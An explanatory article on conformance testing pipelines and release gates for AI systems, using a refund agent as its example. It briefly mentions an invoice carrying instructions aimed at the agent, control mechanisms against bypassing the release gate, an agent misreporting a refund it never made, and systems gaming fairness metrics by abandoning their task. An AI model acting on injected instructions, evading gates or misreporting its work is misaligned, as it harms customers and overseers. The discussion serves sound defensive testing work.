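# Conformance testing pipelines for AI systems: the conditions a release should have to meet

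## What conformance testing is and what changes with AI

Conformance testing checks whether a product meets a written specification, such as a telecommunications standard or the definition of a programming language. A tester derives tests from the specification, runs them on the product and records a verdict for each. Makers of network equipment and compilers have used this method for decades. AI developers can build it into a conformance testing pipeline, a series of automated and human steps that checks every new version of a system and blocks its release if it does not meet a required condition. The older uses supply much of the vocabulary and a fairly exact understanding of how little a passed test can prove.

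### Protocols and compilers

A protocol is a set of rules by which machines from different makers exchange messages. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994), part 1 of international standard 9646, sets out how a laboratory should test products against the protocols of Open Systems Interconnection, a family of networking standards. The supplier first fills in a questionnaire about which capabilities the product has. The completed questionnaire is called the implementation conformance statement. The laboratory checks that the specification permits the declared combination of capabilities, then uses the statement to select tests. It tests every mandatory capability, but only those optional ones that the supplier claims. A second form gives the technical details of the product and its surroundings that the laboratory needs to run the tests. The laboratory then runs the selected tests on the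 implementation under test, which is the part of the product being tested, and keeps a log detailed enough for someone else to verify each verdict.

A conformance test ends in one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. A pass means that the outcome is evidence that the product conforms to the requirement being tested, and that the tester detected no violation elsewhere in the exchange. A fail means that the outcome shows the product does not conform, or that something else in the exchange violated the specification, even if the test had another purpose. An inconclusive verdict means that the outcome supports neither a pass nor a fail. For example, a test of how a product closes a connection is inconclusive if the product declines to open one and the specification allows it to decline.

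Under the ISO/IEC standard, a test case should also be complete enough for the tester to assign an unambiguous verdict to every possible outcome, and it should run in isolation from other tests. Repeating it on the same implementation under the same conditions should lead to the same verdict. Most protocols are too complex to test exhaustively, for both technical and economic reasons, and the standard notes that testing "detects errors rather than their absence". The standard does not cover performance, robustness or reliability. Testing gives a laboratory confidence that the product has the required capabilities and behaves correctly in representative exchanges.

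Compilers, the programs that translate source code into something a computer can run, posed a similar problem. The US Department of Defense wanted every Ada compiler to implement the same language, and its Ada Joint Program Office oversaw a scheme for testing them. The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* gives the results for a compiler that the company Verdix submitted in November 1985. The compiler passed 1,865 of the suite's 2,162 test programs and failed none. Another 231 did not apply to it, 221 of them because they used floating-point numbers with more digits than it supported. The remaining 66, about 3 percent of the suite, were excluded because the tests were faulty.

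The largest group in the suite was 1,273 legal programs that checked their own results as they ran. Another 800 programs contained deliberate errors, and the compiler had to detect every error. Without them, a compiler that also accepted illegal code could have passed. Examiners checked the compiler's output for these 800 programs by hand. When the compiler missed an error, they made a smaller program containing only what it had missed and tried again. They did this for 15 tests.

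The compiler passed 1,865 tests and failed none, but the Ada Validation Facility's results applied only to the computers, operating systems and compiler versions that the report identified. The organisations that signed the report expressly did not warrant that the compiler was free of other departures from the standard.

### Sound and exhaustive suites

*Conformance testing with labelled transition systems* (Tretmans, 1996) gives a precise account of the gap between passing the tests and meeting the specification. It models specifications, products and testers as sets of states with labelled steps between them. A real product is a physical thing with no such model attached, so the theory assumes that one exists, although the tester does not know it. This assumption is called the test hypothesis. Conformance is then a relation between the model of the product and the model of the specification,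 and somebody has to choose that relation before any test makes sense.

One of Tretmans's candy machines shows why the choice of conformance relation matters. Suppose the specification is a machine that lets a customer insert a shilling and then pick liquorice or chocolate. A second machine takes the shilling, then internally selects one sweet and offers only that. Both machines can produce the same sequences of events, so the second conforms if conformance means only that no sequence falls outside the specification. But a customer who wants chocolate gets stuck when the second machine offers only liquorice. Tretmans therefore uses a stricter relation, under which a user may get stuck with the product only where the same user could have got stuck with the specification.

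He also separates inputs, which the environment controls, from outputs, which the system controls. The best-known relation built on this separation is input-output conformance, or ioco. Write out(x after σ) for the set of outputs that a system x can produce after a sequence σ of inputs and outputs, and count silence as an output too. An implementation i conforms to a specification s if, for every sequence σ that s allows,

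out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ).

In words, the implementation produces only outputs that the specification permits at that point, and it never stays silent where the specification requires an output. The formula does not restrict what the implementation does after an input that the specification leaves out. If the specification for a candy machine does not mention foreign coins, a machine that empties its whole stock on receiving one still conforms.

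With the relation fixed, Tretmans defines what a test suite can achieve:

- A suite is sound if every conforming implementation passes it.
- It is exhaustive if every implementation that passes it conforms, so that no faulty one gets through.
- It is complete if it is both.

It is easy to make a test suite sound or exhaustive, but hard to make it both. An empty suite is sound because no product can fail it, and a suite that fails every product is exhaustive.

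A simple example is a machine whose only input is a shilling. Its specification requires it to dispense exactly one sweet, liquorice or chocolate, after each shilling and then wait. A tester inserts 1,000 shillings and checks that one sweet comes out each time. The test is sound, since a conforming machine cannot fail it. But a machine with a defective counter, which works 1,000 times and then keeps the 1,001st shilling without dispensing a sweet, also passes. Raising the number to 5,000 does not fix this, because for any finite number of shillings, some faulty machine fails on the next one. Tretmans concludes that in almost all practical cases a complete suite would be infinitely large, and that practical testing has to settle for soundness.

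A finite number of tests can establish conformance if the tester knows something about the inside of the machine. Suppose the machine is deterministic and has at most ten distinct resting states. Within ten shillings it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it can only repeat itself, so if the first ten sweets are correct, all later ones will be too. van den Bos, Janssen and Moerman (2018) construct suites of this sort for ioco. Their suites detect every faulty implementation up to a given number of states, provided that test execution is fair, meaning roughly that repeated runs eventually bring out everything the system can do. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) also gives a finite complete suite, within a fault domain fixed in advance and under assumptions about both specification and implementation. *A conformance relation and complete test suites for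 I/O systems* (2019) proves exponential lower bounds on the size of complete suites for ioco, so for some systems a complete suite must be very large, however well the tests are chosen.

Fairness matters because a system may behave differently on two runs of the same test. Another of Tretmans's machines accepts a shilling and then either supplies liquorice or enters a state where it supplies only chocolate. A test that inserts a shilling and asks for liquorice passes on some runs and fails on others. Tretmans counts this as a failure because an implementation passes a test case only if every possible run passes. A tester must therefore run each test several times, and in theory infinitely many times, before giving a final verdict.

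### Benchmarks, red-teaming and conformity assessment

Capability benchmarks and red-teaming both resemble conformance testing. A capability benchmark scores how well a system performs some kind of task, and people use the scores to compare systems. A score of 92 percent on customer-service questions becomes a pass or a fail only once someone has written down the lowest acceptable score and the reason for it. In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a system misbehave, changing their approach as they go. They can find failures that no requirement anticipated, but finding none is weak evidence that any particular requirement holds, because they may never have tried the relevant case. A developer can turn a red team's findings into fixed tests, which then become part of conformance testing.

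Conformity assessment is the wider procedure for establishing that a product meets its requirements, and it may include document review, audit and certification as well as tests. The similar names cause confusion, and ETSI's *Advanced Testing Methods (ATM)* (1993), a vocabulary from the European telecommunications standards body, treats "conformance" and "conformity" as synonyms. It does distinguish two acts that may follow the tests: certification by a third party, and a declaration of conformity, which a supplier makes about its own product. ETSI advises against calling the declaration "self-certification" because the word suggests that a third party was involved. Legal duties mostly attach to conformity assessment as a whole, with testing as one source of evidence.

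### What changes when the system is an AI

Suppose an online shop puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent consists of a language model from an outside supplier, a prompt containing the shop's instructions, and two tools, one that reads account records and one that issues refunds. The shop's specification has four requirements. The agent may read only the record of the customer who has logged in. It may refund an order only once, and for no more than the customer paid. Any refund above $100 needs a staff member's approval. When the agent turns a customer down, it must politely give the true reason.

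Suppose the shop tests the third requirement with an angry customer who demands $150 back at once. A language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same message can lead to different replies and perhaps different uses of the refund tool. If the agent tries to pay without approval in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs will show no violation about nine times out of ten. Under Tretmans's rule such an agent fails the test, but a tester who sees no violation can't know this. ISO/IEC's condition that a repeated test should give the same verdict no longer holds for a single conversation, but it can hold approximately for a failure rate over many conversations.

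The fourth requirement is also awkward because somebody has to decide whether a reply was polite, and two careful readers may disagree. Whatever makes that decision is called a test oracle, which can be a reference answer, a rule, a person or another model. Most of the legal Ada programs contained their own oracle and printed a pass or fail message at the end. The refund agent has an equally good oracle for some of its duties, since a script can compare the amount of a refund with the price of the order, but there is no such script for the wording of a refusal. Because the specification is partly in ordinary language, writing the test more carefully cannot meet ISO/IEC's requirement for an unambiguous verdict on every possible outcome.

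Customer messages, unlike Ada programs, have no grammar that separates legal inputs from illegal ones. Both sets are infinite, but the Ada test writers could work through the language standard chapter by chapter. Customers may mix languages, invent order numbers, or attach an invoice that contains instructions to the agent. A specification won't cover most such cases, and a relation like ioco allows any behavior where the specification doesn't cover the input. That gap was harmless when someone put a foreign coin in a candy machine, but an agent that can move money needs rules for inputs that nobody listed, such as a limit that applies whatever the customer has written.

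A bound on the number of states does not help the tester either. An agent's next reply depends on the conversation so far, so every different conversation may put the agent in a different state. The number of states is finite in any real system, but far too large for a complete test suite to be practical.

Finally, the system under test keeps changing. The Ada results lapsed, in effect, with the next version of the compiler, and everyone could see the version number. The refund agent becomes a different system, which the earlier results don't cover, whenever an employee rewrites a sentence of the prompt, someone edits the refund tool, or the supplier updates the model, possibly without changing the product name.

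Testing specialists knew several of these difficulties well before language models. *Principles of Model Based Testing*, a set of tutorial slides by Tretmans, lists uncertainty, nondeterminism, partial specification and large state spaces among the challenges of generating tests from models. The refund agent has all of these problems, and its specification is also vague. The older methods still apply to part of it. Ordinary code inside the refund tool can reject any payment above $100 that lacks an approval, whatever the model produces, and a script can confirm on every release that the version on the server is the one that was tested. The shop can only estimate how the model itself behaves. A pipeline has to handle both verified facts and estimates, and it goes wrong if it presents an estimate as a verified fact.

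### From data to operation

The refund agent's pipeline begins with past conversations and the shop's refund policy. Engineers may use this data to fine-tune the supplier's model (train it further) and, separately, to write test cases. They then assemble a candidate, an exact version proposed for release, including its model weights, prompt, tools, safeguards, settings and intended use. The candidate goes through automated tests and human reviews, each of which leaves an evidence record naming the version, the date, the tester and the rules in force. Some conditions are invariants, which every candidate must satisfy, such as the rule against opening another customer's record. A release gate then releases or holds the candidate based on the evidence records. A fail-closed gate also holds the candidate when required evidence is missing, invalid or inconclusive, so a test that crashes halfway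 blocks the release just as a failed test does. A released candidate goes first to a small share of customers, in a staged rollout, and the shop widens that share only while the results stay acceptable. Monitoring continues for as long as the agent runs. When a complaint reveals a refund that broke the policy, engineers turn it into a new test that the next candidate must also pass.

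## Turning safety requirements into conditions a pipeline can check

The release gate in the shop's pipeline needs conditions that are true or false, but the shop's specification is written in ordinary sentences. Someone has to translate those sentences into conditions, and every translation involves choices that the wording leaves open. A developer who starts from a law or a published description of how a model should behave has to do the same, usually with vaguer sentences.

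### From a sentence to an invariant

Take the shop's rule that any refund above $100 needs a staff member's approval. To make an invariant of it, the engineers have to settle five things:

- Scope: which actions the rule covers. The engineers decide that it covers every payment through the refund tool, including store credit.
- Condition: what has to be true. Before the tool pays out more than $100, a named employee must have approved that amount for that order. An approval for another order does not count.
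- Evidence: what a checker looks at. Here it is the payment log, the approval log and the result of a test that asks the tool for $150 without approval.
- Tolerance: how many violations are acceptable. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, so the engineers allow none.
- Response: what happens on failure. In operation, the tool rejects the payment. Before release, the gate holds the candidate.

Someone still has to decide whether a customer's returns from two separate orders, at $75 each, need approval because they total $150.

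Legal duties take more interpretation. Article 9 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires continuous risk management throughout a high-risk system's life. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns part of that duty into a check on a chatbot that looks up its answers in a collection of documents. The pipeline stores a hash of the collection, a short string computed from the contents that changes whenever they do. If the hash has changed since the last assessment, the system needs a new evaluation, even if the model is the same. Depending on the kind of change, the scheme calls for automated tests within four hours, an additional human review within 48 hours, or a complete reassessment. The condition is exact but much narrower than Article 9, and any change to the documents triggers it, whether someone corrects a typo or adds a thousand false documents.

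A rule about behaviour may have to be split into parts that are checked separately. Suppose a shop wants its agent to refuse refunds politely and give the true reason. If the refund tool logs which rule blocked each refund, a checker can compare the log with the reason in the reply. The log doesn't show whether the reply was polite, and careful readers may disagree about that, so it makes little sense to allow no failures on politeness.

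Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of translation on whole policy documents in *Executable Governance for AI*. Their pipeline uses language models to extract rules, each with fields for its source, scope, conditions, exceptions, requirement and possible evidence. A language model then marks a rule as testable if there is an objective pass-or-fail test for it. The testable share was 85.7 percent for the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which protects medical data in the United States, and 75.0 percent for Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, but only 33.3 percent (17 of 51 rules) for Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which contain the technical duties for high-risk systems. None of those 17 rules listed the system's inputs and outputs as evidence, so a checker would need other material, such as logs, configuration files or signed statements. On this count, a pipeline built from the AI Act's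 text would mostly check records and procedure, and its developers would have to supply the behavioural tests.

The extraction is also unreliable. It found rules in only about 55 percent of the AI Act passages where human annotators had found some. Datla and colleagues list recurrent errors, including dropped qualifiers, missed cross-references and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". If an "unless" is dropped, the rule is reversed in the cases the exception was written to cover.

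### Four kinds of invariant

A tolerance of zero suits the $100 rule but not every requirement the shop has. Separating invariants into four kinds helps, because each kind needs different evidence.

A rule for every action applies to each step the agent takes, and a single violation breaks it. One example is the refund agent's rule "no refund above $100 without approval". The refund tool's code can enforce this rule as long as there is no other way to make a payment. The pipeline has to confirm that the candidate includes this code and that the code works.

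A bounded failure rate limits how often something may go wrong under stated conditions, for example "the agent discloses another customer's data in at most 1 percent of attack attempts". An access rule can stop the account tool from opening other customers' records, but it can't stop the model from disclosing names and addresses it may have memorised if the engineers fine-tuned it on past conversations. The 1 percent limit means little without a description of the attacks, because crude attacks will produce a lower rate than attacks written by specialists. Neither rate applies to ordinary customers. The shop therefore has to choose a fixed collection of attacks when it sets the limit, and run enough attempts for the measured rate to be informative.

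A relation compares the agent's behaviour in two connected cases, as in "rewording a request does not change the decision". If a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for order 4417" gets a refund, the same customer should get one after writing "refund 4417 now!!" Testers can check this without knowing whether the refund is due, but an agent that wrongly refuses both requests will pass. They also have to define what counts as a rewording, because a message adding that the parcel arrived broken contains a new fact, which may properly change the decision. The relation also needs a tolerance, since even identical requests can lead to different decisions.

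A procedural rule concerns the release process, for example "every required check has a valid record for this version". A valid record is, roughly, an authentic and unexpired pass for the exact candidate. The gate in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) takes the list of required checks from the policy in force, not from the software that schedules the tests. A scheduler that omits a check can therefore delay a release, but it cannot cause a candidate to be released without that check.

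### The conditions at issue in a release

The following table applies these ideas to the refund agent. The last column separates facts from estimates.

| Invariant | What the pipeline checks | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tested version equals released version | Hashes of weights, prompt, tools and settings match the test records | A fact about every listed component |
| Evidence complete and current | Each required check has a valid record | A fact about the records |
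| Test environment contained | The agent under test cannot reach real payments or customers | A fact about the known routes out |
| Behaviour within stated bounds | Measured failure rates stay below their limits | An estimate |
| Safeguards present | The approval check is installed and rejects a trial refund of $150 | A fact about its presence, and some evidence that it works |
| No path around the gate | Only the gate can put a version on the server | A fact about the known routes in |
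| Rollback rehearsed | Staff restored the previous version in a trial, within a set time | A fact about one rehearsal |

Establishing that a system is contained and that nothing can bypass the gate is harder than it looks, because engineers can only close the routes that somebody has thought of. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) narrows the problem for an agent's actions by allowing only one route. A control component issues a single-use token for each action it permits, and the agent's tools reject any action without a matching token. Soni used a program to check all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of this mechanism and found none in which an action got through without a token.

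A checker that never reports anything could also produce such a result, so Soni made deliberately broken versions of the model, and the checker found a way around the token in four steps. The shop can run a similar test by removing the approval check from a copy of the refund tool and confirming that the pipeline holds that copy. Soni's results are self-graded, as the paper acknowledges, and the exhaustive search covers only a small model of the control logic, not the learned parts of the system.

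### Policy written as code

Developers increasingly write rules of this kind in a formal language that a program can evaluate, a practice called policy as code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes one such program, an engine called Open Policy Agent, which relies on another program to supply structured data and then returns a decision. For the refund agent, the data might be the amount of a refund and the name of the employee who approved it. The engine cannot settle questions that require more than comparing fields, such as whether a change to a program fulfils a requirement written in prose.

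Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use a logic language called Datalog to check an agent's actions immediately before they happen. One of their rules blocks a protected call that lacks an approval. Adapted to the refund agent, it becomes:

`Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Over100(a), not HasApproval(a).`

The system denies action *a* if it is a refund, exceeds $100 and has no approval. Datalog reaches a single definite answer for any finite set of facts, so this check is never inconclusive. But the guarantee depends on the monitor intercepting every payment, the facts it receives being correct, and the rule expressing what the shop wants. If a bug marks every refund as approved, the engine will apply the rule correctly and still allow them all.

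Writing such rules by hand is slow, and several groups have tried using language models to do it. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translates written access policies into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. Of the policies that the pipeline accepted, 95.3 percent compiled. The rules passed 82.2 percent of the positive tests and 98.9 percent of the negative tests that the pipeline generated. A positive test usually requests something that the rule should allow, so the rules that failed seem to have been mostly too strict. But because the same pipeline produced the rules and the tests, a mistake from misreading a sentence could appear in both and go unnoticed.

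*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds a language model that judges whether the generated rules match the intent of the original instructions. *interwhen* (2026) has a model write a formal specification from the policy, then a checker with a mathematical proof that it matches the specification. The proof does not cover the translation from prose to specification, where an "unless" can get lost. The paper also lists instructions that are hard to turn into checkable rules, such as "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". Somebody who knows the shop's refund policy therefore still has to read the generated rules and test them on cases with known answers.

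When safety requirements are written as code, testing and operation can share them. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes a file of rules that allow an action, deny it or refer it to a person. The live agent and the test software both read this file, which removes one way for the tested rules to differ from the rules the agent follows.

### Putting numbers on legal duties

Governance-as-Code, the framework behind the document-collection check, is a larger attempt of this kind. It has 43 pass-or-fail criteria for duties under the AI Act, with the rules written in Rego. It checks 15 criteria on data and risk before deployment, 14 on robustness and output at the deployment gate, and 14 on human oversight and logging during operation. Each run leaves a record that names the relevant article of the Act.

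Article 15 requires "appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" but gives no number. Paul and Nandy calculate the lowest acceptable pass rate on a set of attacks as

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ).

Here τ_baseline is the pass rate that the provider claims in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and τ_floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. Suppose the shop claims that its agent resists 99.5 percent of attacks, tolerates a drop of one percentage point and accepts a floor of 99 percent. Subtracting the drop gives 98.5 percent, which is below the floor, so a candidate must resist at least 99 percent. This is one way to arrive at the 1 percent limit on disclosures. A provider that claims less in its documentation gets a lower threshold, but never below the floor. The threshold therefore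 depends heavily on the floor, and a small shop may not find a published benchmark that resembles the attacks on its own agent.

For Article 10, which asks providers to examine their data for "possible biases", the framework uses a relation. Testers change only the customer's apparent age, income, region or gender in a request and compare eight measurable features of the replies, including the strength of the recommendation, the share of hedging words and the reading level. The criterion fails if any feature differs by more than chance would explain, after a correction for running eight tests. Small tests are easier to pass, because a statistical comparison on little data seldom finds a difference, so the shop would also have to set a minimum number of requests.

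Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two company systems that experts had also audited by hand. One was an advisory chatbot answering 12,000 queries a day, and the framework found all eight problems that the auditors had confirmed. For example, the company had rebuilt the chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks without any reassessment, while the rate of invented answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent on a fixed set of 500 questions. The other system wrote marketing texts, and the framework found all four of its known problems. The system's safety filter blocked 99.2 percent of overtly harmful texts but let through 34 percent of subtly misleading claims. For the chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing the failures.

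The labour saving is plausible, since machines are good at comparing hashes and counting missing records. The match with the auditors is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison covers only two systems and 12 problems and includes no count of false alarms, and Paul and Nandy point out that the "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act. We also learn little from it about problems that no criterion anticipated.

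### Combining the results for components

A pipeline would need to do much less testing if it could work out the safety of a whole candidate from results for its parts. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes the Composable Assurance Framework for this purpose. The framework's basic unit is a machine-readable assertion with six fields: an identifier for the property, a plain description, a metric, the measured value, the evidence (including a hash of the tested part) and the context in which the result holds.

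The framework has three operations on assertions. Propagation updates an assertion when a part changes, aggregation combines assertions about several parts, and dependency makes one assertion valid only if others are. In Zhao's example, a chatbot's search score counts only if the training run of its search component finished properly. This rule is sensible because it keeps a lucky score from a broken training run out of the release decision. In operation, the chatbot's rate of factual errors must stay below 3 percent, and the pipeline automatically restores the previous version if the rate rises above 4 percent.

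The arithmetic for combining values is less secure. In the chatbot example, developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80 percent to 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95 percent. The framework takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

This figure is right for a document picked at random, but which documents the chatbot looks up depends on what customers ask. If half of their questions lead to the new documents, the average accuracy of what the chatbot looks up is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875. With a threshold of 0.90, the pipeline would release a chatbot whose accuracy in use is below the threshold.

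In another example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and Zhao suggests the lower score as a conservative value for the pair. Whether it is conservative depends on how the votes combine. If the pair is right only when both models are right, 0.6 is the best possible score, and the score drops to 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 if the models never err on the same input.

Some dangers exist only when tools are combined, so better arithmetic would not solve the whole problem. Suppose the shop gives its agent a third tool, which sends emails. Engineers test the email tool on an agent that cannot access account records, and the record tool on an agent that cannot send email. Neither agent can send a record outside the shop, but the agent with both tools can email a customer's record to a stranger.

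Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this in mathematical form. Write cl(A) for everything a system can eventually do if it starts with the capabilities in A, and call A safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden. Let *r* be reading records, *e* sending email and *f* sending records to strangers, and suppose that *r* and *e* together make *f* possible. Then

cl({r}) = {r}, cl({e}) = {e}, but cl({r, e}) = {r, e, f}.

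Each set is safe on its own, but their union is not. The proof needs only these three capabilities, and Spera notes that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs of tool-using systems from two public benchmarks and reports that 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that joint dependencies are common but does not show how often they are dangerous. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method.

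A pipeline can quickly compute cl(A) for an assembled candidate and hold the candidate if cl(A) contains anything forbidden. The calculation finds only combinations that someone has entered as rules. Palumbo and colleagues check for a combination while the agent runs, blocking a message to an outsider if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data, although none of these conditions alone would justify blocking it.

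Groups of models can also go wrong without gaining any new capability. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that the output of several interacting models can change dramatically with the models' order, and that early judgments can spread through the group whether or not they are correct. Testing each model alone would not reveal either effect. The shop should therefore base its release decision on tests of the assembled candidate, with the final prompt and all the tools in place. It is still worth testing single parts earlier, because those tests find many faults with little effort.

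### The proxy objection

Critics can object that a pipeline like this replaces the real requirement with something easier to measure. Measuring eight features of a text is not the same as measuring fairness, and comparing hashes doesn't amount to managing risk. Developers also tend to improve whatever the gate measures. An agent that refuses every refund would pass both the $100 rule and the check that rewording a request doesn't change the decision. The position paper on interacting models describes real systems that met fairness metrics by no longer doing their task.

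Paul and Nandy reply that the Act does not set numerical thresholds, so anyone who judges compliance has to choose them, even a human auditor who never writes them down. Their framework records each threshold with its source so that outsiders can dispute it. They concede that their eight features will miss some biases, and they say the main risk is misplaced confidence, since a pass certifies only that the criteria in the pipeline were met.

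Declaring the judgment behind a threshold is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary, because an undeclared judgment is just as arbitrary and much harder to challenge. It does not stop developers from building to pass the test rather than to meet the requirement, and publishing the threshold may even help them do so. The shop can make that harder by pairing every restriction with a test of usefulness, such as a minimum share of valid claims that the agent must refund. Soni's method also helps, because the developer writes the acceptance tests before building the feature, and the gate accepts a self-improving system's changes only if externally verified accuracy rises. In one run, the gate rejected a version of a small model that had become more confident but not more accurate.

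How much of the objection remains depends on the requirement. The check on refunds above $100 is nearly identical to the rule it enforces, but a politeness score captures only part of what the shop means by a polite refusal. For cases like this, Zhao proposes that the gate require a signed expert review as well as the measurements. An employee would read a sample of the candidate's refusals and sign a judgment, and the gate would hold the candidate until then.

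## Testing behaviour when there is no single right answer

An employee can read fifty of the refund agent's refusals and sign a judgment about them, but nobody at the shop has time to read thousands of conversations for every new version. Software has to do most of the testing, usually without a reference answer, because many different messages could politely and truthfully refuse the same refund. Testers may instead compare the decisions on two related requests, check whether a stated property holds across many generated inputs, look at what the agent did to the shop's records, or have another model judge whether a reply follows the written rules. These checks can also be wrong, so a pipeline needs ways to test them.

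### Comparing the answers to related inputs

The shop's rule that rewording a request must not change the decision is an example of a metamorphic relation, a required relation between the outputs for two related inputs. Testers have used such relations since 1998 on programs whose right output they don't know. Someone who cannot work out the square of 1,234.5 can still require a squaring program to give the same result for −1,234.5. In general, a relation between two inputs has the form

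R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the system, x₁ is an ordinary input and x₂ is a changed version of it. The test reports a violation if the inputs satisfy R_in but the outputs do not satisfy R_out.

For the refund agent, the tester starts with a collection of customer messages. A program rewords each message, sends both versions to the agent and lists the pairs that led to different decisions.

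In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old models. In about 561,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18 percent of the time on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0 to 80 percent.

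The authors read more than 900 of these violations and judged that only 62 percent were real faults. In some of the false alarms, the program had changed the input too much. For instance, it misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, so a different answer was not a fault. In others, the two outputs differed but were both right, as when a model called Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one answer and his "successor" in the other. The squaring program has neither problem, because negating a number and comparing two numbers are exact operations. The shop can avoid the second problem by comparing the decisions in the refund tool's log instead of the texts. Cho and colleagues had no trouble comparing outputs in a task with only three possible answers.

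The relations also missed many wrong answers. The test questions came with known answers, which the relations did not use but the authors could use to check the model's answer to each original input. In about 27 percent of all tests, that answer was wrong but the relation held, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the changed input. In another 10 percent, the answer was wrong and the model violated the relation. The relations therefore flagged only a little over a quarter of the wrong answers. They were more useful in the 11 percent of tests where the original answer was right but the model violated the relation. In those tests, the model probably answered the changed input wrongly, and an ordinary test with a reference answer would never have tried that input.

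In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial document services made the same decision when given the same content as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV. This matters to any business whose customers attach files. One service had to decide which of two patients should receive care first. It gave them equal priority when their records were in plain text, but when the same records were in a CSV table, it put one patient first and cited the patients' jobs. Across 48,000 runs, the decision depended on the format in 41 percent of cases on average.

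Average scores can hide such changes. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the service built on Anthropic's model was right 55.4 percent of the time with Markdown files and 57.2 percent with JSON files. But its answers to 16 percent of the questions changed between the two formats, and most of the gains and losses cancelled out. A pipeline that compared only accuracy would treat the formats as equivalent.

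The 41 percent probably overstates the effect of the format, because these services also contradicted themselves when the format stayed the same, even with the randomness setting at zero. In one combination of service and task, only 11 percent of CSV cases led to the same decision in all three runs. The shop should therefore send some messages twice without changing them, measure how often the results differ, and count only the violations in excess of that rate. Cho and colleagues reran each of about 99,000 violations nine more times, and found that 62 percent appeared in at least six of the ten runs, but only 28 percent appeared in all ten.

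A violation is also hard to repair. In ordinary software, engineers can usually trace a failed test to a particular place in the code. In a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes, and the shop may only be able to change the prompt or filter the output. Sometimes the fix is simple, though. Controlling which file format reached the service let Zhang and colleagues reduce the changes in decision by up to 44 percent.

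### Generated inputs and a stated property

Some requirements apply to each output on its own, such as "the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid". In a property-based test, the tester supplies a property like this and a generator, a program that produces random inputs. The test software runs the system on these inputs, checks whether the property holds, and reports any input that breaks it, preferably cut down to the shortest version that still does. The test might show that the refund tool pays $25 in cash and then $20 in store credit on a $40 order, because the tool checks the cash and credit totals separately.

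Such a test can only find bugs that its generated inputs trigger. If the generator always creates customers with a single order, the test will never find a bug that appears when two orders share an invoice. These tests take little compute for ordinary code, so the shop can run many thousands on every release. Generating inputs for the model is harder because random strings don't resemble what customers write.

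*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate test messages from the published behaviour rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 118 statements in all. For each statement, the generator first invents situations in which the rule matters. For OpenAI's rule that a model should be "rationally optimistic", one situation is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The generator then writes messages for these situations, a model answers them, a second model rates the answers, and the ratings guide the next round. The researchers kept 20 messages per statement, 2,360 in total, and checked a small random sample by hand.

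This method turns a page of prose into thousands of tests with little human work, but its failure rates are hard to interpret. It selects messages with a spread of ratings so that both good and bad answers occur. A model that passes 80 percent of these messages may pass far more or far fewer of the messages that real users send. GPT-4.1 also wrote the messages, answered them and rated the answers during generation, so the tests may expose GPT-4.1's weaknesses better than those of other models. The shop would have the same problem if it generated tests with one supplier's model and then used them to compare suppliers.

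### What the agent did

The refund agent can write "I've refunded your order" without having called the refund tool, or refuse a refund it has already paid. A tester who reads only the replies will miss both faults, so tests of agents often use scripted scenarios. Each has a copy of the shop with invented customers and orders, a customer script and a required result. In one scenario, a customer demands $150 for order 4417, and afterwards the copy's records must contain no payment and exactly one open request for staff approval. The software compares the records with this requirement and outputs a pass or fail with the log of the agent's actions.

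*ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines this approach with metamorphic relations. It pairs descriptions of the same task that should leave the system in the same final state, such as a booked meeting. The test compares the final states, so the agent may take different steps and phrase its replies differently, and the test does not need a program to decide whether two texts mean the same thing.

Checking only the final state misses some violations. If the agent opens another customer's record and closes it again, no balance changes, and the violation appears only in the log of tool calls. But requiring an exact series of calls is too strict, because an agent that harmlessly looks up an order twice would fail. It usually works better to specify the final state and a list of forbidden actions, and allow anything else.

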